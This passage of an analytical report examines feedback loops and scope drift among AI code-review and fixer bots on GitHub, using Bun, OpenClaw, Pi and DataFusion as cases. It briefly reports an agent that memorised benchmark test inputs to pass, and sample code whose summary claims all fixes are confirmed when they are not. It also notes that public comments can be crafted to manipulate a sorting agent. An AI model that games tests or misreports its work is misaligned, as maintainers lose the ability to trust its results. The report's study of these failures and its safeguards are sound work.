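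Shah and colleagues found that repositories with more agent-written pull requests tended to have lower CI pass rates (rank correlation −0.34). They suggest that more agent activity may make CI less reliable. But they compared different repositories, so the result doesn't show that the pass rate fell in any one repository as agents did more work there. Repositories with more agent-written pull requests may have stricter tests, harder tasks or a different mix of agents.

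Part of the correlation may come from small samples. If every run had an 81% chance of passing, roughly the overall rate in the table, a repository with a single run would show a 100% pass rate about four times out of five, while one with 100 runs would almost always show less. The busier repository would usually rank lower even though its runs were no more likely to fail.

A blogger argued from the finding that agents' failures lead to retries, which put more load on GitHub's servers and cause more failures. Each step is possible, but the study didn't measure retries or server load. It also can't support the blogger's claim that agents fail CI more often than people, because it included no human-written pull requests for comparison.

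One push often starts several workflows, such as tests, a linter and a build, and a single faulty commit can fail all of them, so several failed runs on a pull request do not by themselves show retries. In part of their analysis, Shah and colleagues examined 2,519 pull requests with a total of 9,012 failed runs, or about 3.6 each. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that unmerged pull requests were more likely to have several failed checks, which may also come from one commit.

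Counting retries would require grouping the runs by commit, then seeing whether the agent pushed again after a failure and whether the same check failed again. Testing the blogger's larger claim would also require separating failures caused by the code from those caused by GitHub's servers.

### What Wikipedia's bots showed about counting

Researchers have misjudged exchanges between bots before, by counting events without knowing their purpose. Wikipedia lets approved bots edit its articles. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied reverts, edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with an average of 3 for people. The paper described these exchanges as fights that could last for years.

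Tsvetkova and colleagues cautioned that the higher count didn't mean bots were more prone to conflict, because bots make far more edits than people and a smaller share of those edits were reverts. Most of the conflicts were between bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed these conflicts ended after 2013, when Wikipedia began to keep those links in a shared database called Wikidata.

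In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis and also looked at why the bots had made their edits. They read about individual cases and sorted the reverts using the short explanations editors attach to their changes. The great majority were routine work, some of it cooperative.

The main example is Addbot, a bot that undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in March 2013. Wikidata had made the old links in each article unnecessary, and Addbot's job was to remove them. Its owner had described the task in advance, and Wikipedia's editors had approved it. The original study ended before 2013, but its method would have counted Addbot's work as a huge conflict.

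Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case because they checked what the reverts were for, though they don't deny that bots sometimes conflict. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still attributes reverts between bots mainly to conflicting instructions, and notes that such disputes can continue indefinitely because the bots keep following their rules. This describes the gemini-cli label loop well but Addbot poorly.

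The direction of the changes helps to tell these cases apart. In the original study, one bot did most of the reverting in 48% of the English Wikipedia bot pairs with more than five reverts. That pattern fits a clean-up like Addbot's. In the gemini-cli loop, the two automations took turns. Taking turns doesn't prove conflict either, since two bots could each correctly update a link as an article moves back and forth.

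Ordinary bot activity on GitHub is easy to mistake for a feedback loop. A bot that closes hundreds of outdated dependency updates is undoing another bot's work, but it is probably doing what the maintainers want. Many bot comments don't ask for any change. In Fatima and colleagues' study, 55.5% of bot comments fell outside the main subjects of code review, and these were mostly about configuration. Counting every bot comment as part of a loop would greatly exaggerate the number of loops.

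A survey of pull requests would also miss loops that run elsewhere on GitHub, such as the gemini-cli loop, which ran on issues.

### Data that would show loops and drift

The table lists the records a researcher would need to measure loops and drift directly.

| Question | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many rounds were there? | The time of each review and commit, and which commit each review examined | Some bots exchange findings before posting them |
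| Did a comment cause a change? | A link from the comment to the commit that answers it | Researchers usually have to infer the link from timing and the lines changed |
| Did a person step in? | Every human message, approval and merge | Agents can act through people's accounts |
| Why did the exchange stop? | The last events and the limits in the bots' settings | Many settings are outside the repository |
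| Did the change drift? | The original issue, the diff after each round, and a test of the reported case | Many issues don't come with a test |

None of the surveys in this section combines these records, but many of the records are public. Li and colleagues' AIDev dataset has separate tables for reviews, comments, commits, code changes and linked issues, along with a timeline for each pull request. A researcher could use this data to estimate follow-on rates. Checking for drift would take more work, because someone would have to write a test or read the code.

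The records should also connect related pull requests. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026), which studied how 33,596 agent-written pull requests are referenced elsewhere on GitHub, describes agents referring to them to correct their own work. If the correction is in a second pull request, a study that examines each pull request separately will miss that round. The paper also found that 43.4% of the references people made were AI-assisted, so even a comment from a person's account may contain text written by a program.

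Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose linking AI reviews to later commits, CI results, merges and reverts. They also suggest that tools record which product and model did the work, what triggered each review and whether a person was involved, which would remove much of the guesswork about accounts. For drift, the most useful addition would be a record of the reported case's result after every round.

Loops may be rare enough that the choice of sample matters. If one closed-loop pull request in 1,000 contained a loop that only outside intervention ended, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's survey would include about 250 of them, but a researcher would need to read about 3,000 pull requests chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding one. A researcher who read only the longest exchanges would find loops faster but greatly overestimate how common they are. It would be better to read most of the long exchanges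 and a random sample of the short ones, which can also drift, then weight the results by how many of each there are.

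## What heavily automated repositories show

Surveys count pull requests and comments across thousands of projects, but they rarely show why work started or whether it was worth doing. A few projects that rely heavily on bots have described their own work in more detail. The main one is Bun, whose bot tries to fix each newly reported bug before a person has looked at the report.

### How Bun's bot handles an issue

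Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025, so most accounts of its automation come from employees of the company that sells the model behind it.

Sumner and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, demonstrated the system at an Anthropic event in London in 2026. When someone files an issue, a Claude-powered bot called robobun tries to reproduce the problem and write a fix. It can't open a pull request without a test that fails on the previous version of Bun and passes on the new branch. CodeRabbit and Claude's code review then comment on the change. Robobun replies or edits the code, and the bots mark the comments as resolved.

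According to the speakers, CodeRabbit is good at checking style and the project's written conventions, while Claude is better at finding faults that depend on code outside the diff. They estimated that Claude's reviews are wrong about 10% of the time. Developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments in Lin and colleagues' study, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 10% is an informal estimate by the vendor's employees and developers also reject correct comments.

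One pull request in the talk, with about 30 comments, was a loop that the speakers presented as working. The number of comments doesn't show how long the loop ran. If robobun replied once to every finding, there were about 15 findings, which could have come from one review or several.

Robobun began as a chat bot that started a container when someone mentioned it, with no link to CI or to the review bots. It has since contributed a workflow to Bun, in *Add GitHub Action to find issues a PR might fix*, that runs when a pull request opens. Five Claude search agents look for open issues the change might resolve, and the workflow posts up to five of them in a comment. The test plan includes a check that a second run doesn't post the same comment again. Another risk is that a fixer bot might treat the listed issues as requests and extend the pull request to cover them all, though there is no evidence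 that this has happened.

Some repairs at Bun begin without a human report. *Bun now fuzzes every language parser 24/7 and routes repros to Claude* (Sumner, 2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that feeds odd input to other programs to make them crash, which runs constantly on every language parser in Bun. When it finds a crash, it reduces the input to a minimal example and sends that to Claude for a fix, which Sumner then reviews. Because no human message starts the process, there is no original request to measure the fix's distance from. But the crashing input specifies the problem exactly, so anyone can run it again to check whether the fix works.

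### The maintainers' case

The best evidence for the system is the work Bun has merged. At the time of the talk, robobun had more commits to the main code over three months than Sumner, according to GitHub's statistics, even though the project hadn't merged all of robobun's pull requests. The bot's merged changes include specific improvements that a user could have asked for. According to Bun's release notes, one change cut the time for one kind of package installation from 20.5 seconds to 2.4 in a large repository. Another stopped Bun from crashing on Windows when a program replaced its standard input or output while running.

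Bun (2026) reports that version 1.4, released in August, fixed over 2,900 issues and added 1,517 passing tests from the test suite of Node.js, the runtime that Bun aims to replace. Node.js developers wrote those tests, so they are better evidence than tests an agent writes for its own code. The totals combine work by people and bots, so they don't show how much robobun contributed.

The maintainers also argue that automation lets them be stricter, because rejecting a bot's pull request avoids the awkwardness of turning down a colleague's work. This is plausible as long as someone has time to judge each pull request, but Sumner and Cherny said that judging whether a fix is right had become the bottleneck.

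When an agent makes the same mistake twice, the maintainers have it add a rule to `CLAUDE.md`, the project's instructions for agents. One rule gives a single command that compiles and runs Bun, because an agent might otherwise test an old build and conclude that its change had no effect.

Sumner took a similar approach when he moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes using about 50 automated workflows over 11 days to translate 535,496 lines of Zig. One Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others tried to find faults in it. These reviewers saw only the diff and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found that the new code freed memory that a library was still using and would later have freed again. When the output was bad, Sumner preferred to change the workflow rather than correct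 the code by hand.

Sherman's reviewer also saw only the diff, and his loop sometimes ran until it reached its limit. Sumner's basic loop avoids this by reviewing each piece of work only once, then applying the comments and moving on to the next task. The weakness is that nobody reviews the corrections. The project relied on its existing test suite to catch mistakes in them, and some later workflows continued until the code compiled or the tests passed.

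People still had to watch the process. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent set aside uncommitted work in a shared folder, another brought it back, and a third discarded changes. The agents were interfering with one another, but this wasn't a feedback loop because none was responding to another's comments. Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands involved. He spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and changing their instructions.

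Willison (2026) quotes an outside view from Paul Dix, who calls the rewrite "absolutely mind blowing". Dix rejects the objection that having the old version to compare against made the job easy. But his own explanation depends on having a system that can verify the result, and Bun had a test suite with about a million assertions. A typical issue, by contrast, comes with a few sentences and perhaps an error message.

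### What the critics object to

Many of the objections are to the Rust rewrite, a pull request of more than a million lines that Bun merged on 14 May. *slopcoding at 90k github stars* collects several of them. One commenter noticed that the listed reviewers were the CodeRabbit and Claude bots. Another found that an existing test now included a pause that made it pass. A pause can hide a timing fault, but it can also correct a test that never waited long enough, and the comment doesn't show which happened here. Robobun's rule about new tests doesn't cover edits to existing ones, so it wouldn't settle the question either.

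Critics also doubt that anyone can read so much code. A commenter in another discussion counted about 15,800 commits by robobun in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner, and concluded that nobody was reviewing them. The count may include commits on branches that Bun never merged, and one pull request can contain many commits. Even if only a tenth reached the main code, that would be more than 50 a day.

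Another complaint is about priorities. One user told Sumner that a bug reported in 2023 still blocked their work while Bun was adding image processing and a built-in browser. Robobun starts on new issues, so it may do little for an old one unless someone directs it to that issue. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026; RIIR stands for "rewrite it in Rust") also claims that Bun has begun adding features mainly for Anthropic's benefit, such as support for programs that run in a terminal. The three checks for drift test whether a change serves its issue, so they can't show whether the maintainers have chosen the right issues.

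In *Zig Creator Calls Spade a Spade, Anthropic Blows Smoke*, a discussion on a Zig forum, a commenter linked to Bun pull request 33864, listed as "ai slop" by robobun. The commenter joked that bots had approved the change and then closed it after recognising their own slop. This would be a striking example of a failed loop, but the joke is the only evidence that it happened, and the pull request's title may not be a bot's judgement.

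Bun seems to use a standard message for such cases. In *GitHub PR #30680 for Bun project flagged as premature AI-generated submission*, quasigloam summarises an earlier pull request that was marked as AI slop and whose description had been replaced to avoid misleading reviewers. According to a press report, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, an automatic flag also appeared on a pull request that removed over 600,000 lines of Zig, an expected step after the rewrite. The label therefore doesn't show who rejected pull request 33864 or why, and the case shouldn't count as evidence that bots reversed their own approval.

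### Two Bun pull requests, step by step

The first example began on 15 May, the day after the Rust merge, when someone opened an issue reporting that the new code failed a check by Miri. Miri is a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust (operations whose results the language doesn't guarantee). According to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, Robobun wrote a fix and Claude reviewed it, but Bun had not merged the change three days after the report.

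The fix was one step removed from the person who reported the problem, and the review was two steps removed. This account includes one review, no second set of changes and no unrelated work, so it shows an automated chain but not a loop. A maintainer may have been checking the fix during those three days, or the fix may have been waiting for attention.

Pull request 31783, *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), was much larger. Sumner opened it on 4 June to resolve 2,327 notes that the rewrite had left in the code, many of them reminders to finish or check something. The work came from an audit rather than a user's issue. About 1,240 of the notes were out of date, and about 495 led to a code fix or a completed check. The change added 13,985 lines and removed 14,705 across 1,025 files.

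Much of the review happened before the pull request opened. Each group of files went through fixes, two independent reviews and then repairs. If the work started with an instruction from Sumner, the repairs were at distance 3 and the first public review comments were at distance 4. A survey that started at the pull request would have missed the earlier exchange.

CodeRabbit then posted 17 comments on the diff and another 14 on code outside it. GitHub can't attach comments outside the diff to a line, so counting only line comments would miss nearly half of the requests. Several of the 14 concerned bugs that the rewrite had deliberately copied from the Zig version. For example, a reversed condition kept Bun from reading small capitals in one CSS setting, and a comment in the code already described it as a probable bug. CodeRabbit was right to point it out, but correcting inherited bugs is a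 bigger task than clearing up notes. A fixer that accepted all 14 comments would have widened the scope of the change.

Each of these comments came with a prompt for whichever agent might act on it, which included the instruction to "Fix only still-valid issues, skip the rest with a brief reason". Sherman had to write the permission to skip issues into his worker's instructions himself. It was useful here because the code was still changing, and one CodeRabbit review had failed when a new commit arrived during it.

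The pull request had eight commits when Sumner merged it on 5 June. There were at most seven rounds, because each round needs a new commit and at least one commit came before the first review. At least one fix led to another. Agents had repaired a fault in hot reloading, which loads changed code without restarting a program. The repair let Bun reach code that had never run, and Bun crashed when a program started a second server. CI caught the crash, a further change fixed it, and the test passed.

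The clearest growth in scope was a later sweep on the same branch, which changed about 18,000 lines to remove references to Zig from comments. This work is close to the original task, and Sumner may have asked for it, so it isn't good evidence of drift. The agents also left 101 notes in place, each assigned to a written plan for later work, because the changes were too risky to merge in bulk.

Sumner asked reviewers to read the riskiest parts closely. Reading all 28,690 changed lines in two days would have required a pace of about ten lines a minute, without sleep. The decision to merge therefore almost certainly relied on tests and the agents' own reviews for most of the code.

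### Where people still decide at Bun

People decide what gets merged. In the talk, Sumner said he would want deeper verification and easier ways to undo a change before trusting automatic merging. Robobun doesn't implement feature requests from issues by default, although someone can ask it to in a chat. Sumner sees new features as a matter of engineering taste and isn't sure Claude's matches his.

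Maintainers also write the agents' instructions and decide when to change a workflow, which gives them considerable influence over code they never read line by line. This approach works best for faults that a better instruction or test can prevent, and less well for changes that are sound but that the project doesn't need, because someone then has to compare the code with the reason for writing it.

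### OpenClaw's flood of pull requests

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that drew a huge number of contributors in early 2026. In January, The Pragmatic Engineer described its creator, Peter Steinberger, as the project's "benevolent dictator", who spent much of his energy on its direction and style. The number of proposed changes soon made that kind of attention difficult.

Bathija (2026) reports in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* that the project received two pull requests a week in December and 3,400 a week by February. The share it merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so the company benefits if readers see the increase as a problem that needs tools.

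OpenClaw may have merged more pull requests even though its merge rate fell. It merged about one a week at the old rate, and around 300 a week at the February peak if the later rate applied then. The project may have gained many useful changes while also having to handle about 3,000 pull requests a week that it didn't merge.

One contributor submitted 106 pull requests in a day, with a median of three seconds between them. Nobody could have checked each one in three seconds, although the contributor might have reviewed them earlier and sent them as a batch. Other contributors repeated one another's work. At least ten people tried to add the same search service, and four of them used the same title. Six people fixed the same bug in another search feature, and two of them submitted their fixes 94 minutes apart with identical titles.

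Bathija suggests that contributors who use the same coding agents tend to produce the same ideas. That may be true, but people also duplicate work when they run into the same bug and don't check whether someone has already fixed it. The study doesn't include a comparison with similar projects whose contributors didn't use agents.

None of this shows a feedback loop, because these pull requests mostly arrived independently. OpenClaw received a large number of them, and at least some showed little sign of human supervision. Bathija's figures also can't show drift, because they don't compare any diff with its issue. The merge rate was 9% for new features and 35% for refactoring, but maintainers may reject a working feature because they don't want it.

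A single automation can create the same kind of pile-up. In *Automation keeps opening duplicate PRs for the same bug*, a Cursor user reported that a scheduled bug search opened a new ticket and pull request for the same fault on every run until someone merged one of them. A maintainer who was away for a few days could return to three to five copies. The schedule started each run, so the copies weren't triggering one another. Checking for existing work would help in both cases. A Bun bot does this, and it flagged pull request 31783 as a possible duplicate of an earlier one.

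### Wrong diagnoses at Pi

Pi is a coding agent whose developers use it to work on Pi itself. One of them, Armin Ronacher, describes in *Building Pi With Pi* (2026) drift that begins before anyone opens a pull request. A user notices a real problem and asks a language model to write it up as an issue. The model adds a confident but wrong explanation, points to unrelated code and suggests a fix. When Ronacher gives the issue to Pi, Pi follows that explanation.

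The developers prompt Pi not to trust any analysis in an issue and to work out its own from the code. Ronacher says this doesn't fully work, because rewriting the issue has already turned a narrow observation into a long list of possibilities. He would prefer a report with the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error.

This complicates two of the checks for drift. Comparing a fix with the issue's original text won't help if the text describes the wrong problem. The distance from a person is misleading when a program writes an issue that is posted from a person's account. A maintainer has to find out what the reporter saw, and a test of the reported case should reproduce that observation instead of the issue's theory about its cause.

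Ronacher also describes how models handle faults in stored data. Pi keeps a log of each session and relies on those logs always following certain rules. When a model is told that a malformed log crashes the code that reads it, the model will often make that code accept the bad data. It may then add a fallback, a way to convert old logs, more debugging output and tests for all of it. Each change can be reasonable, but the better fix is usually to find out why Pi wrote a malformed log and change Pi so that it can't.

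A test that opens the malformed log would pass with either fix. A reviewer would notice the difference only by knowing that such a log should never exist. This is drift in the sense that code is added to handle a symptom, though it does stop the reported crash. Ronacher's repeated experience on one code base is enough to identify the problem, but he gives no count of how often it happens.

Pi also has a problem with volume. The repository automatically closes issues and pull requests from new contributors, and the maintainers reopen the ones they want. Over 90 days, Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outside the company that owns Pi. The repository automatically closed 2,504 of them. This count doesn't measure their quality, because the rule depends only on who sent them. The maintainers later merged 60 of the 714 automatically closed pull requests, or about 8%. The rate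 for first-time contributors at OpenClaw was similar, at 8.2%, but the two projects have different rules and the groups don't match exactly.

Developers at Pi supervise their agents closely. A developer may have several agents investigating different issues at once, but then reviews the results one at a time and gives a command to finish each job. Ronacher doesn't report bots triggering one another, so Pi shows that drift doesn't require a loop. He contrasts Pi with Bun and OpenClaw, which he calls "fully detached, automated software engineering". That description overstates how automated Bun is, since its maintainers still choose features and decide what to merge.

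### Correct code for the wrong problem at DataFusion

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he writes that AI-generated code is often "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or fixes only the symptom of a deeper fault. He adds that all three failings are common in code written entirely by people, so his account doesn't show that agents drift more often than people.

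The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. At the busiest times, CI jobs waited more than seven hours to start.

Lamb also describes an exchange that resembles a bot loop with a person in the middle. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he writes that his review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. The contributor gives Lamb's comment to a model and passes the answer back. Lamb learns little from this and could have asked a model himself.

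On GitHub, such an exchange looks like a conversation between two people, but only one of them may be thinking about the code. The other isn't providing the supervision that readers would expect from seeing their name. The exchange stops as soon as Lamb stops commenting, so it isn't a fully automated loop. Most of the work falls to him, since writing a comment takes far more effort than passing one on.

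Lamb sees a related problem in code review, where maintainers increasingly seem to approve a pull request only because a coding agent has approved it. He now looks through approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes far more often than he used to.

Lamb's examples show what this can achieve. In pull request 25318, long comments made the code hard to follow. Lamb asked the author to read them and explain them in their own words, and after a few rounds the number of added lines fell from 1,526 to 1,164. Pull request 25811 began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and the project merged a version with 191. Lamb says the final version showed the change in behaviour clearly.

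In these two exchanges, further rounds made the change smaller, the opposite of what happens in a drifting loop. The reviewer asked what the code was for and whether a person could check it. Lamb picked the examples to show that such requests work, so they aren't evidence of how often such requests fail.

In the third example, different authors sent several pull requests for subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each added a special case for a new kind of query and introduced several bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution. This is closer to a growing cycle than anything else Lamb reports, because work meant to fix one query left more faults to fix. He doesn't say whether the new bugs prompted the later patches, so his account doesn't establish a feedback loop.

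DataFusion shows both high volume and the kind of misdirected work that drift produces. The maintainers supervised closely, but Lamb believes many contributors hardly looked at what their agents had written. He thinks most of them mean well.

### Two accounts that endorse each other

*The Web of Slop*, by a maintainer of several open-source projects, describes an exchange on a project connected with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. One account posted a detailed proposal for controlling what agents may do, citing a draft internet standard and four implementations. Within hours, a second account endorsed the proposal, offered to help write an example and linked to its own product. The first account accepted every suggestion.

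The support was less independent than it looked. The person who opened the issue had also written the draft standard. Anyone can submit such a draft without review. Three of the four implementations came from the same person, under two company names, and the fourth came from the account that endorsed the proposal. The two accounts also commented on each other's work elsewhere.

The maintainer's evidence suggests that the two accounts were used for promotion. They answered each other and agreed on everything, much like two bots in a loop, but their exchange produced no code. The evidence doesn't show whether programs ran the accounts, whether people used a model to write the comments, or how closely anyone supervised them. The maintainer noticed similar behaviour on another project because two comments from unrelated accounts followed the same pattern. Each comment praised the approach, named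 a gap, offered the account's own product to fill it and finished with a summary.

A triager bot might treat such an exchange as evidence of demand. If the label it applies starts a coding agent, a promotional proposal could become a pull request without a maintainer's agreement.

### Why spectacular cases come first

People tend to write about a repository when something unusual happens there. The table gives the closest description of each case and a likely reason it drew attention.

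| Case | What it shows | Human supervision | Why it drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Loops that can end; no confirmed drift | People merge and set direction, but can't read everything closely | A million-line rewrite by the vendor of the model |
| OpenClaw | Volume | Strong direction from its creator in January; little sign of checking by some contributors | Very fast growth |
| Pi | Drift without a loop; volume | High | Its developers build a coding agent and write about using it |
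| DataFusion | Misdirected work; volume; relayed AI replies | High among maintainers, apparently low among many contributors | A backlog that maintainers couldn't clear |
| Mutual endorsement | Promotion | Unknown | A maintainer recognised the pattern |

The published cases can't show how common loops or drift are, even among heavily automated projects, because some cases are more likely to be noticed and written about than others. Large numbers attract attention even when the mechanism is simple, as with the gemini-cli label loop. People have little reason to write a blog post about a review bot that finds one real fault, gets a fix and stops, and a change that drifts by 30 lines may go unnoticed.

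Successes are similarly selected. Sumner and Cherny chose which pull requests to show in their talk, and Sumner's account of the rewrite includes only bugs that the reviewers caught. A fairer test of robobun would take every issue from one month and record whether the bot reproduced it, how many rounds the review took, whether a maintainer merged the fix and whether the problem came back.

These are also popular public repositories, which strangers can fill with pull requests and promotion. A small team with a private repository would see much less of either. But its review bot and fixer can still get into a loop if they respond to each other, and there will be fewer people to notice it.

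## Setting limits on automated exchanges

A small team can't watch every exchange between its bots, but it can decide in advance which bots may trigger one another, which comments lead to changes, when an exchange stops and when a person takes over. Several companies and projects publish such rules and describe in detail what they do, but offer few measurements of whether the rules improve the code.

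### Which bots may start a fixer

Devin has three settings for comments from bots, and only an organisation's administrators can change them. Under "No bots", the default, Devin ignores these comments. Under "All bots", it treats them like comments from people, which Cognition warns may cause an infinite loop with a review bot. Under "Selected only", it ignores all bots except those on an approved list. Cognition recommends this setting for most teams and suggests adding one bot at a time.

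The default prevents most loops but leaves useful bot comments unanswered. If a security scanner reports a real vulnerability, a person has to notice the report and pass it on, a chore that automatic fixing should remove. The default also applies to Devin Review's findings, although new accounts now have automatic fixing turned on for those.

As an exception to the default, Devin always processes a bot comment that contains "lint check failed", so that it can repair CI failures. If its repairs keep failing the linter, the exchange could continue even under "No bots", a setting that Cognition describes as preventing any risk of infinite loops.

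An approved list admits comments by account, not by type. Workflows that use GitHub's built-in token all post as `github-actions[bot]`, so a team that approves this account to let Devin see test failures also lets in every other workflow's reports and reminders. Approved bots can also get a response without mentioning Devin, even if the team requires people to mention it.

A maintainer can instead stop the loop at the reviewer. Cursor lets a team run Bugbot once per pull request and skip later commits, which ends the loop but leaves the fixes unreviewed. AgentArmy's *Autonomous PR Review Loop* describes a workflow that allows repeat reviews, but only on pull requests labeled `review-loop`, where Claude acts as the fixer for three named review bots. Removing the label stops the loop. The workflow also sends Claude at most one fix request per commit, even when all three bots review it.

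### Sorting comments before acting on them

An approved bot can still be wrong. *PR Review Loop*, from the documentation for the open-source equipment tracker Shelf, describes a workflow that gives each bot comment to a separate agent. The agent rereads the code and returns one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The problem exists in the current code | Fix it |
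| Stale | An earlier change already fixed it | Reply with the evidence |
| False positive | The problem never existed | Reply with the code that proves it |
| Out of scope | The problem is real but unrelated to the pull request | Reply without changing the code |
| Conflicts with a rule | The suggested fix would break one of the project's rules | Use an alternative that follows the rule, if there is one |
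| Escalate | A person needs to decide | Leave the comment open and unanswered |

The agent must cite something it has read for every verdict and escalate whenever its confidence is low. In *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop*, Sherman's worker must meet a similar standard before it dismisses a comment.

Shelf requires the agent to escalate some requests to a person, however confident it is. These include requests to add a dependency, edit workflow files, run a command quoted in the comment, or disable a test, and anything that involves security or payments. Shelf's repository is public, so anyone can post a comment designed to manipulate the agent. The sorting agent can read files but can't run commands or use the network, so the only direct damage such a comment can do is cause a wrong verdict.

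The out-of-scope verdict is Shelf's main protection against drift. To work well, it needs the original issue, not just the latest description. pbakaus's *resolve-agent-reviews* gives coding agents simpler categories: true positive, false positive and uncertain. Uncertain comments go to the user. But a real bug in unrelated code counts as a true positive, so the agent may fix it and widen the pull request.

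Precise comments are also safer to act on. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), a study of automated security repairs, found that vague reports tend to lead to edits spread across files, and that later rounds are then used to undo the side effects. Shelf's agent must include a sketch of the fix with each valid verdict, which may help keep the change local.

Shelf doesn't report how often its verdicts are right. The filter that Lin and colleagues tested would have discarded about half of the comments that developers didn't reject. An agent that can read the whole repository may do better, but a project should check a sample of the agent's dismissals before relying on them.

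### Four rules for stopping

| Stop when | Failure it prevents | Failure it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange reaches a set number of rounds | An endless exchange | Real bugs left unfixed, or drift before the cap |
| The exchange has used a set amount of time or money | Runaway cost, even within one round | Many cheap rounds, or a fix cut off halfway |
| The bots go quiet | Stopping while a bot still has new comments | An endless exchange, drift, or a bot that is silent because it failed |
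| A test of the original problem passes | Finishing while the tested problem remains | Other defects, or an endless exchange if nothing passes |

Three rounds is a common cap on automated exchanges. AgentArmy uses it by default, and Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, hands a pull request to a person after three attempts. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this cap. It tests six setups in which a language model repairs its work after a compiler error or a failed test, using three models and up to ten repairs. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four repairs.

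The best cap still depended on the setup. Compounding the average gains suggests that a basic chat-style loop completed about 26% more tasks after ten repairs than after three. For a code-writing tool that received the tests at the start, the difference was about half a percent. The study didn't include review bots or measure unnecessary changes, so it can't show how many rounds of review are worthwhile.

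A cap can cut off useful work. In *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user with 20 bugs complained that automatic fixing had stopped partway. According to the reply, the bot makes at most three automatic fixes per pull request in 24 hours when it pushes to the existing branch.

An exchange that stops at its round limit can also look finished. When the email-change test in Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* reached its limit, the number of blocking findings had risen from one in the first review to seven. Contrast Security recommends calling in a person if that number hasn't fallen between the last two rounds. AgentArmy uses separate labels for pull requests that finished and those that reached the limit.

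The number of rounds a budget allows depends on the reviewer. At Anthropic's $15 to $25 per review, $100 pays for four to six reviews. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports an average of $1.19 per review for the internet infrastructure company's own system, so $100 would pay for about 84. A limit on model spending wouldn't have stopped the gemini-cli label loop if, as seems likely, neither script called a model.

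Ending an exchange when comments stop requires knowing that the reviewers have finished. Under pbakaus's instructions, which set no cap on rounds, the exchange ends after ten minutes without a new comment. Reviews by Anthropic's bot and Copilot often take longer than that, so the watcher could stop before either had commented. Copilot sometimes replies that it has reached its quota instead of reviewing the code, and Shelf does not count that reply as a clean review.

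Review comments can be marked resolved without a fix. AgentArmy treats a comment as resolved once GitHub marks it "outdated", which happens when the line changes, even if the change doesn't solve the problem. Shelf has an agent check outdated comments against the current code. Greptile's *Auto-Fix Workflow* offers a command that repeats until the company's reviewer gives a confidence score of 5 out of 5, but the stopping point still depends on the reviewer's assessment.

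Only the test is tied to what the person reported. Bun's requirement for a test that fails before the fix and passes after it is a version of this rule. But an agent can pass a test without solving the problem. *Knowing When to Stop*, a post by the venture capital firm a16z, describes an agent on the SpecBench benchmark that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. A second test that uses different data and is hidden from the fixer would make this harder.

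A project can combine these rules, for example by using the test to decide whether the work is finished and a cap to decide when to give up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding a check for repeated actions. gptme's *Detect and Break Repetitive Action Loops* shows one that compares a new comment with the last ten and, if it is too similar, posts a final summary and stops. But the summary in its sample code reports that all fixes are confirmed, even though repetition doesn't show that they are. Listing the comments that remain open would be safer.

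No one appears to have published a comparison of these four rules on the same pull requests, so for now a maintainer has to choose based on which failure the project can best tolerate.

### When a person has to decide

Having a person decide whether to act on each comment before any code is changed prevents the most unnecessary code. GitHub tells people to check each fix its code-quality tools suggest, then apply it, dismiss the finding or ask Copilot to do the work. This approach takes more of a person's time than the other options, because someone has to read every comment.

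Shelf puts the decision slightly later. Its loop commits changes on the developer's own computer, but a person has to push them to GitHub. Although the loop has no cap and never stops by itself, it can't run repeated rounds unattended, because the review bots don't see new code until someone pushes it. This protection weakens if the person pushes without reading the changes, as does the approval step in GitHub's token rule if the person approves without reading.

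If comments remain after the three-round cap, AgentArmy opens an issue for a person to decide and holds the pull request until they answer. Waiting until the cap leaves the person fewer comments to consider, but the code may already have drifted by then. The trigger map should show that opening this issue doesn't start another coding agent.

Cognition describes a process in which people review changes only after the bots have applied their fixes and CI has passed. This interrupts people least, but they have to judge all the changes at once. Earlier human comments don't necessarily make that review easier. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that people involved in AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent instead of evaluating its work separately. Projects that merge automatically after a bot's approval, as many of Sherman's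 repositories do, remove the final human review.

Deciding whether a comment belongs in the pull request saves the most work if it happens before anyone writes code for it. A disagreement between bots can wait until the exchange reaches its cap, when a person can see both positions. Someone should check the reported case just before merging, because any earlier result may be out of date.

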